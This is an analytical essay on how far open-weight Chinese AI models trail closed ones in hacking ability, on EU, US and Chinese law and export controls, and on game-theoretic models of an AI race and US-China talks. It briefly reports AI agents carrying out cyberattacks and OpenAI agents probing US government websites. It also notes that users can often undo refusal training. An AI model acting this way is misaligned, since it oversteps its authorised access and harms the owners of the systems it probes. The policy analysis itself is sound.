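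AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, compared with the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. In a simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 as equal in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older.

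Epoch AI puts the average lag across all subjects at four months, which is at the lower end of AISI's range. But Epoch likens the accompanying 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Its later analysis of hacking alone put the lag at six to seven months.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) suggests that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on long cyberattacks because they generalise less well. Jack Clark, who writes it, co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI is more cautious. It has fewer tests of long attacks than of short tasks, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

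All these lags measure how long open-weight models took to catch up with earlier closed models. Preparation time depends on how long they will take to match the latest ones, and it will be longer if closed models have just made an unusually large advance. AISI saw such an advance in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that its lag figure of four to seven months doesn't predict when open-weight models will catch up with those two.

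The network attack gives one direct measure of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. A closed model first completed the attack in April. Kimi K3 had completed it once, and its weights were available on 27 July, so within four months anyone could download a model with some chance of completing the attack. Open-weight models will take longer to match the reliability of the best closed models, and in July Kimi K3 was far behind them on exploits.

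A safeguard on a leading closed model probably gives about four months before an open-weight model can sometimes do what the safeguard blocks, and perhaps six to eleven months before one can do it reliably. The six-month figure comes from the lag Epoch reports for hacking. The eleven-month figure comes from scaling01's forecast that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's general ability by March 2027. It is especially uncertain because that forecast doesn't measure hacking.

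These months help if software companies use them to fix flaws. They help much less with old equipment that nobody updates, which will be just as vulnerable when the open-weight model is released.

### What European law can demand

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

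The Act exempts developers of open-source models from the documentation and representative requirements if the licence is free and open and the weights are public. They must still provide the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", whose developers must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

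Until recently, the best Chinese open-weight models were below that threshold. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, and lists both licences as unrestricted. EU rules therefore probably required only a copyright policy and a data summary from DeepSeek for V3.2.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably crossed the threshold. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses, and K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of its parameters at a time. It would reach 10²⁵ operations after

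10²⁵ / (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens,

or 16 trillion. Moonshot's total may well be higher, since Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion, according to Luong. The licence may also disqualify K3.1 Pro from the exemption, because guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025 do not count a licence as open if some commercial users need a separate one. Moonshot would then owe the EU the same duties as OpenAI.

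The Commission may not be able to enforce these rules. Since August 2026 it has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to withdraw a model. But a company with little property in Europe can ignore a fine more easily than one with offices there, and a withdrawal order can't delete copies that Europeans have already downloaded. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) also finds significant gaps in how the Act and its code of practice deal with open-weight models.

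The European Commission has more power over European companies that use the model. Under its guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU can become responsible for the developer's duties. The Commission can easily enforce the rules against such a company, but the company didn't train the model and may be unable to describe the training data.

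### What American state laws can demand

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report serious safety incidents and publish information about each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. But the law covers only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same threshold as California's law.

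To reach the threshold, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens, more than four times as many as Qwen3-Max used. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached about 4% of the threshold. Neither law therefore imposes any obligations on DeepSeek for that model, and probably none on Moonshot for K3.1 Pro, even if a court accepted that a company in Beijing had to comply.

A legal threshold based on computing operations works best on the companies that reach a capability first, because they usually use the most computation. Companies that follow need less because of published methods and sometimes distillation, so they can build models with similar abilities that the law doesn't cover. Lowering the threshold would cover some of these models, but also many smaller American developers.

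An Illinois law on AI in employment, also in force since January 2026, avoids the problem by regulating the user. It bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring or promotion and requires them to tell workers when they use it for such decisions. An employer in Chicago has to comply whether its software runs on GPT-5.5 or on a downloaded copy of Qwen. This approach works well for harms caused by an identifiable business, but hardly at all for hacking.

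### What governments have tried

The best-known attempts to enforce European rules against DeepSeek have targeted its app. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data, after DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In June Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful and asked them to consider removing it. Apple and Google have large businesses in Europe, so officials there can put pressure on them even if DeepSeek doesn't respond.

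Australia, Taiwan and the states of Texas and New York have banned DeepSeek's app from government devices. Such bans are easy to enforce because the government owns the devices. They also address a risk of using the app, which sends users' questions to DeepSeek's servers. A model running on a company's own computers doesn't have to send anything to China.

None of these measures stopped anyone from downloading DeepSeek's weights. The Commission has been able to fine developers under the AI Act only since August, so its willingness to fine a Chinese company is largely untested. The United States has no federal control of its own. Its repealed rule on model weights exempted published ones and applied only to exports.

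### The case for open weights

Limiting open-weight models would also have drawbacks. AISI warns that releasing them creates an irreversible risk, but it accepts that they bring real benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to an outside company, and a business can build on its own copy, which the developer can't change or discontinue. Researchers can study the weights directly, as some of AISI's safety researchers do.

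Public weights also make independent testing easier. Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3, a regulator or university with enough chips could examine it without the company's consent. With a closed model, outsiders depend on the access the developer allows. If outsiders find that an open-weight model is dangerous, they can't withdraw it, so testing does the most good before release.

Access to open-weight models matters most to people whom American companies don't serve. Fortune (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China or Hong Kong. Foreign governments and companies that can use American models may still worry that Washington or the developer could cut them off, and a downloaded model protects them against that.

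Defenders also need models that will discuss attacks. A filter on a closed model can't always distinguish a security engineer studying malicious code from a criminal writing it. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish their weights, used open-weight models to defend itself against an attack. Moonshot similarly argues that organisations could use an open-weight model to find faults in old software that gets little attention.

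Restricting closed models still seems useful, although some people argue that it has become pointless. In a July test, Kimi K3 wrote no complete exploit in 41 attempts, while a closed model wrote 20. This suggests that Uren (2026) was premature in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had closed the gap and that governments could no longer keep offensive hacking skills from malicious users. Uren's advice to prepare for attacks is still sound, since the restrictions delay access by only months.

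### Whether Chinese companies will stay open

Some Chinese companies already keep their strongest models closed. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models but sells Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as services. This hasn't yet kept much capability from the public. Qwen 3.6 Plus scores 149.1 on Epoch AI's index, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released the same spring with open weights, scores 151.6, and the margins of error overlap. As long as one company near the frontier publishes its weights, another's decision to stay closed makes little difference to what people can download.

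Moonshot has tried to publish a strong model with weaker hacking skills. The Indian Express reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting faults, the model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the changes scored 90.5%, so the published version failed twice as often. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures.

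This safeguard should last longer than training a model to refuse, which users can often undo easily, because users would have to teach the model the missing skills. But it is modest, since K3.1 Pro still did better on the test than Kimi K3, whose weights remain available. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the two models share the same base, in which case K3.1 Pro may retain much of what Kimi K3 had learned about hacking. Moonshot's stated aim, to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", is also narrow. An open-weight model with no safeguards could match the best closed model and still meet that standard.

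Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in late October and released the weights on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that developers can now run the model independently. After the launch, outside testers had less than two weeks to find a serious problem while Moonshot could still hold the weights back.

Beijing may eventually decide how much Chinese companies can publish. Nusca's *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026) reports that in July the commerce ministry discussed limits on foreign access to advanced models, both open and closed, with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. Draft export controls followed in October. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, even though the controls were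 still a draft.

Press reports differ on which models the draft covers. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a restriction on models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* treats important data as a separate ground for restriction and adds a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. On Shivam's reading, the draft would cover Kimi K3.1 Pro because of its number of parameters alone, although California's law probably does not cover the model.

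For now the government seems willing to let companies publish. The draft would simplify procedures for open-source models, for example through automatic licences. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open-sourcing their models, according to a state-media account cited by The Business Times. But companies that could once decide for themselves whether to publish now have to register first, and the ministry could make approval harder to get. Stricter approval could keep future Chinese models off foreign computers more effectively than any European or American law, though the government can't recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have.

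## The China argument in domestic regulation and in talks between states

American and European laws have little effect on a model made in Beijing, and many politicians and executives conclude that such laws shouldn't slow their own companies either. They argue that a safety rule would slow domestic developers and let Chinese developers, who are only months behind, overtake them. The country that passed the rule would then lose its lead, and its people would face the same dangers from models it could no longer influence.

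Losing the lead could also make defence harder. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and called frontier American laboratories the best defence. That blame is too broad, because American companies' own agents carried out the attacks that prompted Amodei's September essay. But Bessent is right that defenders benefit from having better models than attackers have.

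The China argument against a domestic rule holds only if the rule would slow companies noticeably, Chinese companies face nothing similar, and someone uses the preserved lead to make AI safer.

### The argument in law and company policy

President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January 2025, and that July his administration published an AI strategy titled "Winning the Race". By then the House of Representatives had passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters of the ban argued that fifty sets of rules would help China, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered burdensome.

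The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit, until December 2027 and August 2028. The change took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards weren't ready and partly for fear that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. Competition with China is a poor reason to delay these duties, because a Chinese company selling hiring software in Germany would have had to meet them too. The delay therefore gives European companies no advantage over it in their home market.

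Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause the development of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That competitor could be OpenAI or Google as well as a Chinese company, so the same reasoning applies between American companies.

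### How much speed a rule costs

If a rule slowed American companies by some fraction and Chinese companies kept their pace, a seven-month American lead would last seven months divided by that fraction.

| Speed lost | How long a seven-month lead lasts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 58 years |
| 5% | Nearly 12 years |
| 10% | Nearly 6 years |
| 25% | 28 months |
| 50% | 14 months |

California's law mainly requires large developers to produce plans and reports. A company with 3,000 employees that assigned 30 of them to this work full time would use 1% of its staff time. The China argument is therefore weak against this kind of rule, even if the actual share is several times higher.

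Testing before release causes a fixed delay, which may be short. UK AISI and CAISI published their partial test of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot announced the model. A full test and any fixes would have taken longer, but a company can do much of this work while it prepares a launch.

The argument is much stronger against a long pause or a limit on computing power, since either could use up the whole lead, but its strength still depends on how large the lead is. Trump told reporters in September that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's measured lag is shorter, at about six or seven months. Trump was explaining why he wouldn't slow down, but if he is right about the lead, the United States could regulate more than most estimates imply without losing it.

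### What China requires of its own companies

China has no single AI law, but it has regulated parts of the industry since 2022. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China must use lawfully obtained training data and prevent the chatbot from producing banned content, including some political content. If the service could influence public opinion, a criterion officials interpret broadly, the company must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. Officials had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025.

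A 2024 technical standard sets out the tests. The developer must write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and sound.

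Rules on chatbots that imitate human companions followed in July 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable their customisable humanlike agents before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported, so Chinese regulation does sometimes lead companies to withdraw products.

Still, these rules mostly concern what the public sees. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a more capable model without asking permission. A government-backed safety framework from 2025 discusses the risks of people losing control of AI and of AI helping to build weapons, but companies don't have to follow it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in the British and American test.

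Chinese companies face a compulsory check before release that American companies do not, so American critics who call China unregulated are wrong. China doesn't, however, impose the limits on dangerous capabilities that some American safety advocates want. Chinese companies have stayed about seven months behind the frontier under this requirement. They might have been closer without it, but they have shown that a country can require such checks and remain near the frontier.

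### Whether anyone spends the lead

A lead makes AI safer only if someone eventually uses it to slow down or take more care. Anthropic did this on a small scale when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which gave defenders a head start. But Bessent's policy is simply "We must stay ahead", and a government that follows this advice every year never uses its lead in this way.

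Supporters of racing can reply that using it up would be irrational. Suppose each country can either race or hold back, and ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Each pair below lists the United States' ranking first and China's second.

| | China races | China holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States races** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **The United States holds back** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The United States and China each get a higher payoff by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

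Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this ranking in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters expect, and that one country's racing makes its rival more likely to race. If a race between both countries is likely to end in disaster, the value of that outcome could fall from 2 to 0. Holding back while the other country races would then be better than joining in, so racing would no longer always be the best choice.

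The disagreement is mainly about how dangerous racing is compared with losing. People who expect a rival's victory to be permanent and AI accidents to be manageable will favour racing. The case for restraint is stronger if accidents could be irreversible and coming second is only a setback.

### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to study how much safety teams choose when they race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

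A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it values that outcome at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about that much. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s* from the leader's success. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

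*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. With any more caution, it would lose to a less careful rival.

If complete precautions would delay a company by 24 months, the upper end of Amodei's "extra year or two", a seven-month lead gives Δ = 7/24, or about 0.29. The table shows the probability of disaster for three leads and three levels of hostility.

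| Lead | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| 7 months | 71% | 42% | 0% |
| 12 months | 50% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages support one part of the China argument, that a short lead leaves little time for caution. They also support diplomacy, since halving hostility has the same effect as doubling the lead. They are not forecasts, because nobody knows how long complete precautions would take or whether they would work.

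The model can also justify domestic regulation. A leading American company's closest rival is usually another American company. If that rival is one month behind, the same arithmetic allows the leader a safety level of only 1/24, or about 4%, at full hostility. A law that slowed all American companies equally would let them stop racing one another and use most of their shared lead over China, which allows a safety level of about 29%. American companies are presumably less hostile to each other than the two governments are, but even with *e* = 0.25 between them, a one-month lead allows only 17%.

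### Information about the rival

Armstrong and colleagues also studied how risk depends on what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random from 0 to μ. When μ is large, skill usually decides the race, and when it is small, a team can easily win by cutting corners. Their formulas give these disaster probabilities for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
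|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team then can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the greatest risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, even two very capable teams will take risks when they are closely matched.

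Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. If *k* is a country's capability minus its safety level, the first country wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where the unsubscripted e is the mathematical constant 2.718. They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. With *k*₁ ahead by 0.1, the first country wins 62% of the time if *m* is 5 and over 99% of the time if *m* is 50.

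More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small reduction in safety raises a competitor's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether sharing information reduces the danger. In one of the paper's examples, with fairly high hostility, sharing information is more dangerous than keeping it private only when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6. Otherwise, sharing lowers the risk by showing weak competitors that they have little chance of winning.

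The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of private information. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 created the opposite problem by showing the United States how close the two countries were. Washington then sped up a space programme it had not treated as urgent.

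Independent tests such as CAISI's and Epoch's make AI more like an open race, in which rivals can see each other's capabilities. It's hard to say whether that helps, because it's unclear how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably the most capable developer wins. Developers can predict fairly well what they will gain from more computing power, which suggests high decisiveness, but an unexpected method can still change the order.

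Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's experiments, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both countries then take fewer precautions, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This version seems closer to AI than the original model, because companies in both countries already run powerful systems. They also find that a country takes less care if it thinks its rival is less concerned about disasters than it is.

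The competitor that is behind may be the most careless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were losing, and also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. They had much less at stake than a company or government would, but the result is a reason not to assume that a larger American lead will make China more careful. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford and colleagues, 2021), a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits to use a risky technology until it has caught up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same work finds that a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

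### Where the models differ from real laboratories

In these models, the race ends when someone wins. Real companies release one AI system after another, and Moonshot can attract customers while months behind. The assumption of a final winner would be more realistic if one system could speed up AI research so much that nobody else could catch up, as many supporters of racing expect.

The models also assume that American and Chinese capabilities advance independently. If slower American progress would slow Chinese companies too, as the AI Futures Project argues, the lead would last longer than the earlier table suggests. Precautions also do not always slow development. Some safety work makes a product better, since customers will pay more for an agent that reliably follows instructions.

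The models also treat each country or company as one decision-maker that loses everything in a disaster. If a company's executives gain a great deal from winning while the public bears most of the harm, the company will take more risk than the model predicts. A government can correct for this with rules and can negotiate with other governments, but the basic model includes neither option.

### Why a close race helps and hinders a deal

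A country with a secure lead of many years has little reason to accept limits. If the lead is only a few months, either country could fall behind, so both have something to gain from limits that apply to whoever is ahead. Countries at nearly the same level also face similar dangers at about the same time, and each can learn from the other's tests.

The same closeness leaves less time to detect cheating. Suppose both countries agree to halve their speed while the United States is seven months ahead, but China secretly continues at full speed. China would draw level after 14 months. If inspectors found out after six months, the United States would still be four months ahead and could respond. If the American lead had started at two months, China would have drawn level after four months, two months before the inspectors found out. American cheating would harm China too, since six months of it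 would extend a seven-month lead to ten.

Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect a better training method or a distillation campaign, so an agreement that limited only computing power would leave both countries other ways to get ahead.

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) considers a bargain in which the follower stops pursuing one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The follower can resume racing if the leader stops sharing, so the bargain can hold without an outside enforcer or perfect monitoring. But when winning is very valuable, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. This may be because a follower just behind would rather try to win, while one very far behind has little to offer.

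Racing also makes it harder to prepare for a deal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and hinders cooperation on safety research. Scientific contacts between the two countries could help officials agree on what to measure, but those contacts have already suffered.

### The calls to slow down in autumn 2026

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them, then coordinate the pace of development with one another, and finally governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second would address the race between American companies, and only the third would require China's participation.

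OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown and said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Later that month OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. The company evidently judged that it could accept at least a short delay, whatever its competitors did.

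Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters on 26 September that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", according to CBS News. This is a reasonable objection to an American slowdown that China doesn't join, but a much weaker one to a slowdown in both countries, which would leave the gap about where it was.

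### The dialogue announced in September

While Trump was rejecting limits in public, his officials were discussing them with China. On 21 September, China Daily carried a Xinhua report that the two sides had held AI talks alongside their trade negotiations (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this their first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

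The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi then visited the White House, where he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control. He and Trump created a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Its purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

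An incident channel would be useful even if neither country slowed its AI development. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack by the US government. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement, notes that the governments had not explained when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share.

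Bessent was more specific on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. Sharing test methods is a modest version of the bargain Stafford and Trager describe, and it reveals little that would help a rival build a stronger model. Trump seems unwilling to go much further. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September.

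### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that the agreement would not affect the competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

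If both governments keep to it, this understanding would go further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Its scope is unclear because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", a much narrower commitment. Under the second, a commander could approve an operation and leave drones to choose their own targets. The United States is also expanding its use of such systems. Frudd reports that seven weeks earlier, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would apply or monitor the agreement.

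Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, although he had refused to put brakes on the technology two months earlier. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would oppose any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

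In his speech at the summit, Trump had opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reports. The two positions are compatible if he wants a private arrangement with Xi and no international body. Beijing wants both a private arrangement and an international body. In 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that would set rules for AI and might have its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

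The United States issued its new rule on rented chips three days before Trump and Xi met, but the meeting went ahead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the rule didn't come up in Trump's opening remarks or China's official summary. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump is now less able to deliver what he promised, because the Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, shortly before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
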